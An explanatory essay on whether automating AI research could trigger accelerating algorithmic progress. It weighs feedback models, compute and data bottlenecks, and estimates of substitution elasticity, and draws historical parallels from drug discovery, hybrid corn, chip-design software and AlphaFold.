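AI systems could help improve other technologies besides algorithms. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied groups of research fields that help one another. They found that such fields can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

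Suppose that a 1% advance in software makes software's yearly improvement 0.8% larger and chips' yearly improvement 0.3% larger. Likewise, a 1% advance in chips makes chips' yearly improvement 0.8% larger and software's 0.3% larger. If only software advances, its yearly improvement grows by just 0.8% for each 1% advance, so its percentage growth falls. The same is true of chips. But if both advance by 1%, the yearly improvement in each grows by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. That is more than the 1% needed to hold percentage growth steady, so percentage growth rises in both fields.

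Real fields would affect one another unequally. Davidson and his co-authors arrange these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the fields as a group feed back on themselves. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

Revenue can also be part of the feedback. More capable AI earns a company more money, which pays for more computing power and data, which make its AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues use the result from Davidson and his co-authors to show how these effects add up. If the feedback through algorithms has a strength of 0.59, feedback through revenue would need to add just over 0.41 to produce self-sustaining acceleration. Part of the revenue feedback could work even if algorithms never improved, because a company can make its models more capable by training them with more computing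 power.

Nobody has measured these channels well. Investors, rather than customers, supply much of the money AI companies spend, so a company's budget may depend more on expectations than on what its models can do. This feedback is also slower, because companies must raise money and build data centres before they can use the extra computing power. A test of algorithms alone could therefore miss an acceleration that takes several years to develop.

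### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

With their values for the other two factors, a gap as large as Naam's would mean that each point on the index adds just 1.5 to 3% to research effort. That is possible. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4% a point if the gain had come from the same 16 points. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

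Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other arguments that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that further progress will take exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress had sped up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this is evidence of depletion, but it leaves open whether feedback could overcome it.

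Evidence soon emerged against Naam's claim that progress had not sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing most of the speedup, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if such an acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

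A doubling of speed does not show that the gains will compound, however, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of new staff and computers. Suppose that hiring and new computers alone would eventually make algorithms 1% better. With feedback of 0.59, that gain leads to further gains of 0.59%, 0.35%, 0.21% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Feedback below the threshold could therefore more than double the pace of progress while staff and computing power kept growing, but progress would slow again if they stopped. The doubling at Anthropic is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate but counts against Naam's figure of 5 to 10, since feedback that weak would raise the pace by only about 10 to 25% in this model.

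Another reply, from Patel (2026) in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is that AI systems do best where they can practise on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has many such problems. For example, a laboratory can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't exploit. Patel answered that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for other text and for images.

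If Patel is right, AI systems will take over more of the research, and each point on the index will add more than 9% to research effort. That would strengthen the second of the three factors. But it would not make new ideas easier to find once AI systems had taken over the research, and acceleration after that would again depend on r.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equations, each improvement takes effect immediately. In the laboratory where β is 0.8, every doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, so the thirtieth takes about six days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. A laboratory could not keep that pace if it needed months to train each new model.

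Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time". It might be a few seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software it uses to run its tools, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips. The short loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

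The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 of how generation time affects growth. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years in total, so in the model, speed becomes infinite after four years.

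Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it can't fall below three months, at most 16 generations fit into four years. Each adds a finite improvement, so the result is finite, however large the improvements are. The generation time must also shrink fast enough. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have taken place.

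Ord concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is much harder to achieve than the equations suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger percentage gain than the last. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth rate is rising, but capability never becomes infinite even if the pattern continues.

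Ord considers one path particularly plausible. AI progress starts at the exponential rate human researchers can maintain. As AI systems take over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the growth rate stops rising, and progress continues at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually the technology approaches some limit and levels off. On this path, the minimum generation time ends the acceleration long before progress ends, even if plenty of ideas remain.

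That limit might offer little protection. Even if automation made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, a laboratory would still make ten years of ordinary progress each year.

Generation time also makes forecasting harder. Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes the strength of feedback at one moment. Ord argues that a reading above 1 is some evidence that an explosion is under way and a reading below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive because the feedback may strengthen or weaken later. Near the threshold, small errors in rough measurements could also reverse the forecast. Ord therefore suggests asking leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

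## Compute, data and other inputs that automated researchers would still need

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still need computers to test their ideas, data to train models, and time to run the tests. It might also need people for the tasks AI systems can't do. If one of these inputs stays fixed and AI researchers can't replace it, adding more researchers eventually stops helping. Progress then slows as the easy ideas run out, as it did in older fields. The main attempt to measure how well researchers can replace computing power produced two opposite answers.

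Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in AI research: running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the final model. The simple equation L = C × A covers only the first.

### How a fixed input limits research effort

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The standard formula combines AI labour (N) and experimental compute (E) into research effort (L):

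L = [a × N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a is the importance of AI labour. N and E are relative to their present levels, so L, N and E all equal 1 today. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L = N^a × E^(1−a).

Suppose the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. Both exponents then equal −1:

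L = 1 ÷ (0.5/N + 0.5/E)

If experimental compute stays at 1, doubling AI labour raises research effort from 1 to about 1.33, and multiplying labour by ten raises it to about 1.8. With unlimited labour the first term disappears, which leaves 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so adding AI researchers alone cannot more than double research effort.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. This is how far research effort rises, with equal weights and fixed experimental compute:

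| σ | 10 times the AI labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no limit |

Near the ceiling, depletion works as it does with a fixed number of human researchers. Take the laboratory whose progress accelerated when research effort doubled with every doubling of efficiency (λ = 1 and β = 0.8). The table gives its growth rate as a percentage of the starting rate, with σ at 0.5 in the middle case:

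| Algorithmic efficiency | Effort never grows | AI labour grows, experimental compute fixed | Both inputs grow with efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 77% | 115% |
| 8 | 19% | 34% | 152% |
| 64 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 230% |
| 1,024 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 400% |

With experimental compute fixed, growth falls from the start. It is later twice as high as it would have been if the number of AI researchers had never increased, but it falls just as steeply.

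Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general rule that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, explosive growth requires β to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. They think a negative β is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then have been enough to produce an explosion.

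When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but acceleration is harder to reach. It requires the return to research effort, r, multiplied by the weight on AI labour to exceed 1, so r must be above 2 if AI labour and compute have equal weights. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending and give it that weight. This leaves AI labour a weight of one third, so r would have to be above 3. All of their central estimates of r are below 3.

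### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute can replace researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. Compute's share of a company's budget should then rise if the company can easily use it in place of staff, because it will buy enough extra compute to outweigh the lower price, and fall if the company needs the two in fixed proportions.

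The companies bought far more compute per employee. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, and those models have grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

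An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose pay stays constant, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using four times as much research compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2. Suppose also that the company's frontier model now takes eight times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much, and the company can run half as many per employee, which gives a σ of 0.5.

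Each specification has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. Poor data is a bigger problem for the second specification. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. An input that stays constant whatever its price will look irreplaceable, so the estimate near zero may largely reflect the assumption.

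The data also contained only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers included people who did no research. Better data may come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but estimating σ would require several years of these figures.

### Smaller experiments and better ones

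In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough, Tom Davidson argues that compute probably won't stop an acceleration until its late stages. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7. If that value applied to AI research, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only five or six times. Davidson gives several reasons to expect AI research to be less constrained than manufacturing.

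Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. When a laboratory needs half as much compute to train a model of a given capability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. AI labour and experiments then double together, so research effort in the formula also doubles, whatever the value of σ. Acceleration again depends only on whether r is above 1.

The sceptic answers that only near-frontier experiments matter, and better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. An improvement benefits both the frontier model and the experiment, so the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell over the past decade, yet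 he sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed.

That history is less decisive than it looks because the leading companies' own stocks of compute also grew quickly. Each company may have been able to run as many large experiments as before, even while the worldwide number fell. There is also some evidence that small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory that tested the idea only at that size might have dropped it.

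Davidson also expects AI researchers to choose experiments better. They could design more informative tests, stop unpromising runs early and make every part of the software faster. Estimates from factories measure the effect of adding workers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of having workers who are smarter or think faster. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. The median answer was six times faster.

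Davidson's most direct objection to a low σ is that it implies an implausibly low limit on the speed of research. If σ were 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. He finds a maximum speedup below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30 times, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in AI labour still raises research effort 10 to 32 times, so the limit would matter only after a great deal of progress.

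This argument depends on a judgement about what brilliant researchers could do with today's computers, which Davidson formed partly by talking to people in the field. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Both sides also apply the formula far outside the range where economists have tested it. Studies of σ typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that algorithms could improve enough within one year to match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, with no new hardware.

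### Experiments on AI research

Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and the next step is to run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. Experimental compute would be a weak limit if a group with a tenth of another group's compute found nearly as many improvements, and a strong limit if it found about a tenth as many.

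A second proposal is to take methods that work in small training runs and test them in larger ones, to learn how often the results carry over. A third is to separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill admit that a test at the size of the best models needs as much compute as training one, which only a few organisations could afford.

A trial of the first kind would show how today's researchers cope with less compute, but not how well much more capable AI systems would cope.

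In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published method for building language models and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, such as an old method with new text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times.

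If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is much slower than the sixfold yearly gain Epoch AI estimated for the best models. The experiment left out secret methods and the later stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. Its small scale may also contribute.

### Algorithms that pay off only in large training runs

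In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how an algorithm's benefit grows with the size of the training run by comparing the modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times.

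Between the two measured points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.6. A company could therefore record a large gain in algorithmic efficiency over the LSTM by training a transformer with ten times the compute, without inventing anything. Two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, produced most of the 20,000-fold gain.

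If this is typical, past estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with fixed compute, because they count gains that came from larger training runs as the result of research. During a software-only acceleration, the runs would stay the same size and those gains would stop. AI researchers would then have to find algorithms that help a lot at the existing scale.

The evidence comes from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs using fewer than 10^17 operations, so the figure for 10^23 operations extends the trend about a millionfold. They did not test the later stages of training, and they took the contribution of better data from other studies. Epoch AI's essay nevertheless cites the result as a reason to think an explosion is less likely. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a year at about 15%.

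Davidson thinks the error is small and shows how a company could correct for it. Suppose the company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient.

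Even a correction of this size would lower r by about a quarter, enough to change the forecast if r is close to the threshold. A laboratory's r of 1.2, for example, would fall to 0.9.

#### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger training runs were not the main source of progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

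If capabilities rose this much without much larger training runs, old algorithms whose advantage grows with scale can't explain most of the rise, but better data might. Epoch AI had already noticed that models improved in 2025 with little growth in training compute, and thought data was the more likely cause.

The disclosure gives an upper limit on training compute for most models rather than a figure for each, so training compute could have grown without passing that limit, and the largest models may have exceeded it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks.

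More importantly, the figures describe training runs, not the experiments that preceded them. At 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost very roughly $200 million, while by Josh You's figures Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was close to $10 billion. Much of that went to serving customers, but the rest could still be a very large research budget. Even if algorithms produced most of the gains, discovering those algorithms could have taken enormous amounts of experimental compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

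Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress may accelerate as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The training figures are compatible with this, but they can't show whether the acceleration would continue with fixed experimental compute.

### Data and elapsed time

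If better data produces most of the gains, a laboratory must keep finding or making it. AI systems can do some of this work by filtering out poor text, rewriting useful text and inventing practice problems with answers that a computer can check. They can also be used to train smaller models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without extending the best ones.

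Other data must come from outside the laboratory. Companies pay specialists to write examples, judge answers and build realistic tasks for models to practise on. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. These purchases suggest that AI-generated data had not yet fully replaced data from people. People produce this data at human speed, however fast the AI researchers work.

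Where AI systems can make their own data, the amount they can make is limited partly by compute. A model that learns by attempting a million programming problems needs computers to run all the attempts. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for each attempt, so this limit should be looser than the limit on data that only people can supply.

Elapsed time is a separate limit, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each test takes 30 days and researchers need ten days to study the result and prepare the next test, they can complete about nine rounds a year. AI researchers who did their part instantly could complete about 12, and adding more of them would not increase that number. Running many tests at once would make each round more informative but no shorter, so Ord's generation time could not fall below the length of a test.

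### Weak links

People could also be the scarce input if AI still can't do some research tasks. Economists call such tasks weak links because the slowest essential task limits the whole result. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which machines do all the economy's software work infinitely well. GDP rises by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

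The reason is easiest to see in hours. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work, two of them on software. If the software becomes instantaneous, the product still takes 98 hours, so the same workers make about 2% more. Software is roughly 2% of US GDP, and when σ is 0.5 the formula works in the same way. In general,

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending on the tasks that machines now do infinitely well. The gain from software is 6% if σ is 0.75. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and by a little under 20% with σ at 0.3.

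These figures are small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so workers don't move to other tasks and better software doesn't speed up invention. The calculation therefore estimates the immediate effect of automation on output, not the long-run effect of automating research.

Weak links could also explain why the gains from older technologies faded. A machine that keeps improving at the same tasks adds less and less, because the remaining tasks hold back the total. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. With a σ of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%. Both figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task became automated, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

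Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, applies similar reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. A small improvement in AI speeds up research in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. If that share is 30%, making the machines 10% better speeds up progress by about 3%.

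The share itself falls as machines improve, because a laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks they do. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a field, σ is 0.5 and the research budget is fixed. These results follow from his equations:

| Cost advantage of AI over people | Machines' share of the budget | Speed of research, compared with people doing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 24% | 2.3 times |
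| 100 times | 9% | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4 times |

The ceiling is 4 rather than 2 because the laboratory can move its whole budget to the half of the work that still needs people. The ceiling would be 100 if AI could do 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 if it could do 99%. Beyond a certain point, an AI system that can do a few more tasks is therefore worth more than one that does its existing tasks better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both kinds of improvement in a model of AI research, in which better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

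The high ceilings depend on the assumption that researchers can move freely to whatever work remains. This is reasonable when that work is judgement or planning, but less reasonable when it involves waiting for an experiment or needs equipment that takes years to build. Human weak links may therefore disappear as AI becomes more capable, but AI research would still need computers. Other sciences have further physical steps, such as the clinical trials that follow drug discovery.

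### Buying more compute with AI revenue

A company can quickly increase its experimental compute by moving computers from serving customers to research, though it gives up the revenue they earned. If research already had a quarter of the company's computers, this could at most quadruple experimental compute. After that, the company must buy or rent more computers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. Tadepalli's version of the formula sets σ to 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.55. Doubling labour alone then makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast.

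If AI labour were so abundant that compute was the only scarce input, research effort would grow as fast as experimental compute. As with chips, technology would grow at r times the rate of research effort. With an r of 1.25 and experimental compute tripling every year, algorithmic efficiency would grow about fourfold a year. If the growth of compute slowed to 20% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 26% a year.

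Spending can't grow at its recent pace for long. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about $40 billion a year. If that kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in three years, or around 8% of US GDP. After spending levelled off, a constant budget would still buy about 30% more computing each year if prices fell by 24% a year, as they have for graphics processors.

New data centres can take years to build, whereas the accelerating laboratory in the earlier model doubled its efficiency in months. Automated researchers would therefore have to work with a nearly fixed supply of compute over a few months, although revenue from better AI can pay for more compute over several years.

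Jones and Tonetti simulate a similar process for the whole economy, in which output funds machines and research, and both raise later output. When automation matches its pace in US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. When every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. AI companies can grow faster than the economy in either simulation for a while, because they draw investment from the rest of the economy. Once they are a large part of the economy, they can grow only about as fast as the whole.

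## What followed when earlier tools automated parts of research

Inventions that changed research itself are a closer parallel to automated AI research than steam and electricity, which mainly changed production. In drug discovery, crop breeding, chip design and the study of proteins, new tools made some research tasks far cheaper or more effective. None of these tools led to a lasting acceleration, usually because a slower step still limited progress. However, in every case people still chose the problems and judged the results, and only chip-design software contributed much to its own improvement.

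### Cheaper tools and more expensive drugs

To develop a drug, researchers usually pick a protein involved in a disease, make chemical compounds that might act on it, and test them on the protein, then in cells and animals, and finally in patients. Many of the early steps became enormously cheaper. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote these estimates from a 2012 review:

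| Task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Making drug-like compounds | up to 800 times as many per chemist per year, through the 1980s and 1990s |
| Sequencing DNA | over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray experiments | at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than 50 years earlier |
| Testing a collection of compounds on a protein | 10 times cheaper since the mid-1990s |

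The inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold rise overall. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors named the trend Eroom's Law, using "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs did not fall. US regulators approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while companies spent more and more on research.

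Approval counts are a crude measure because a vaccine that ends a pandemic counts the same as a drug that barely improves on an older one. But the industry's financial returns on research also fell, and a change in what regulators count as a new drug could hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

### Old drugs as competitors

Scannell agrees that drug companies have used up some opportunities, but he doesn't think they have run out of ideas. Chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds, and many proteins that drugs might act on remain unexplored. He considers the success of earlier drugs the most important cause of the slowdown.

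When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell copies, often at about 10% of the original price. These generic drugs made up around a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new antidepressant has to compete with good, cheap generics, so companies have less reason to look for one. They have moved to diseases where research has had less success, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread.

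Companies also gave up some productive methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried many experimental drugs directly on patients, who had little of the protection patients have today. Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive, though it would horrify people today.

AI research has no close equivalent to competition from generic drugs. A new drug often has to replace an old one, but a new training algorithm can usually be added to existing ones, so laboratories keep their earlier gains.

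### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley propose a further cause, which concerns the tests researchers use before trying a drug on patients. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs in the same order as trials in patients would. They measure predictive validity as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true level of performance in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation determines how closely they match. Suppose 1% of candidates would work in patients, and a company develops only the candidates whose scores put them in the top one in 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000. The model then gives these chances that a chosen candidate works:

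| Correlation between test and patients | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 35% to 46%. Improving the correlation to 0.6 raises the chance to 52% without extra tests. If the test is poor, with a correlation of 0.2, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the chance only from 6% to 9%. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 in the correlation as small, if they could detect it at all.

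They argue that good tests tend to fall out of use because they succeed. For example, animals with bacterial infections were a reliable guide to which antibiotics would work in people. Companies found the antibiotics, the patents expired, and researchers moved on to diseases with worse tests. The average test may therefore have become less valid even as testing became much cheaper, and a small loss of validity could cancel out a large cost saving.

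This explanation could account for why drug candidates were more likely to fail in clinical trials in the 2010s than in the 1970s, despite the new tools. It remains a hypothesis, because companies never try most candidates on patients and so nobody can measure predictive validity precisely. Still, it is more specific than saying that researchers have picked the "low-hanging fruit", which Scannell and Bosley criticise as circular when the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has slowed.

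### A partial recovery since 2010

The number of new drugs approved each year has roughly doubled since about 2010. Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because more new drugs treat rare diseases. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to design a valid test, so the recovery came where Scannell and Bosley's argument implies it would.

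Research has not clearly become more efficient overall. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analysed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that each new drug costs over $3.5 billion and concluded that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive", mainly because many candidates still fail in late trials.

Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that large drug companies' expected yearly return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, which are widely used for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Expected returns depend partly on forecast sales, so one very popular class of drugs can raise them even if finding drugs is no easier. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion to $2.67 billion over the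 same 15 years.

### Hybrid corn

Before hybrid corn, breeders mostly used self-fertilisation to produce increasingly specialised natural varieties. The new technique, double-cross hybridisation, combined four parent lines in two rounds of crossing. Cockburn and colleagues credit it with starting a long period of systematic innovation in agriculture. It let breeders make varieties that the older approach could not produce, so its benefit is hard to express as a saving on one task.

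Breeders still had to develop hybrids separately for each region, because a hybrid that suited one region's soil and climate might do badly in another. Each time, they had to choose new parent lines and grow the resulting hybrids in local fields. Each new hybrid gave its region a one-time gain (a level effect), and gains for the country as a whole lasted longer because they arrived region by region.

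Hybrid corn didn't lead to a lasting acceleration, at least in the later part of the twentieth century. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US corn yields were growing no faster in 2009 than in 1969, even though research on corn seed had risen 23-fold. Hybridization may still have made breeders far more productive than they would otherwise have been. But each further improvement took more research, and better corn didn't increase the number of breeders. Hybridization also couldn't much shorten the months a crop takes to grow, which limited how often breeders could test their results.

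### Chip-design software

Chip-design software is a closer parallel to AI that improves AI. An engineer describes what a circuit should do, and the software helps turn that description into a layout of transistors and checks the layout for errors. The software runs on earlier chips, so a better chip can help engineers design its successor.

The saving in labour must have been very large. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors on a chip for each researcher in the industry rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Engineers can save work by repeating blocks of circuitry, but they could not have placed and checked billions of transistors by hand.

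Chips continued to improve at a steady pace even after software could produce their layouts. People still had to decide what a chip should do, and companies still had to develop new manufacturing processes and build the factories. These steps took years, no matter how quickly the layout was finished.

The software may still have been essential, since progress might have slowed badly without it. The historical record isn't enough to separate its contribution from that of the growing workforce, but it does show that feedback can exist for decades without accelerating progress if it passes through only part of the research process.

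### AlphaFold and the study of proteins

AlphaFold is the best-studied case of an AI system taking over a research task. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can act on it. Working out one shape used to take months or years of expensive experiments, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. As of 2020, biologists had worked out the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins, according to Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*.

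In July 2021 Google DeepMind released free structure predictions from AlphaFold 2 for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and it later released millions more. For a biologist who needed only an approximate structure, the cost fell to almost nothing. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, either directly or through other work, and estimated that it was part of the methods in 218,000 articles.

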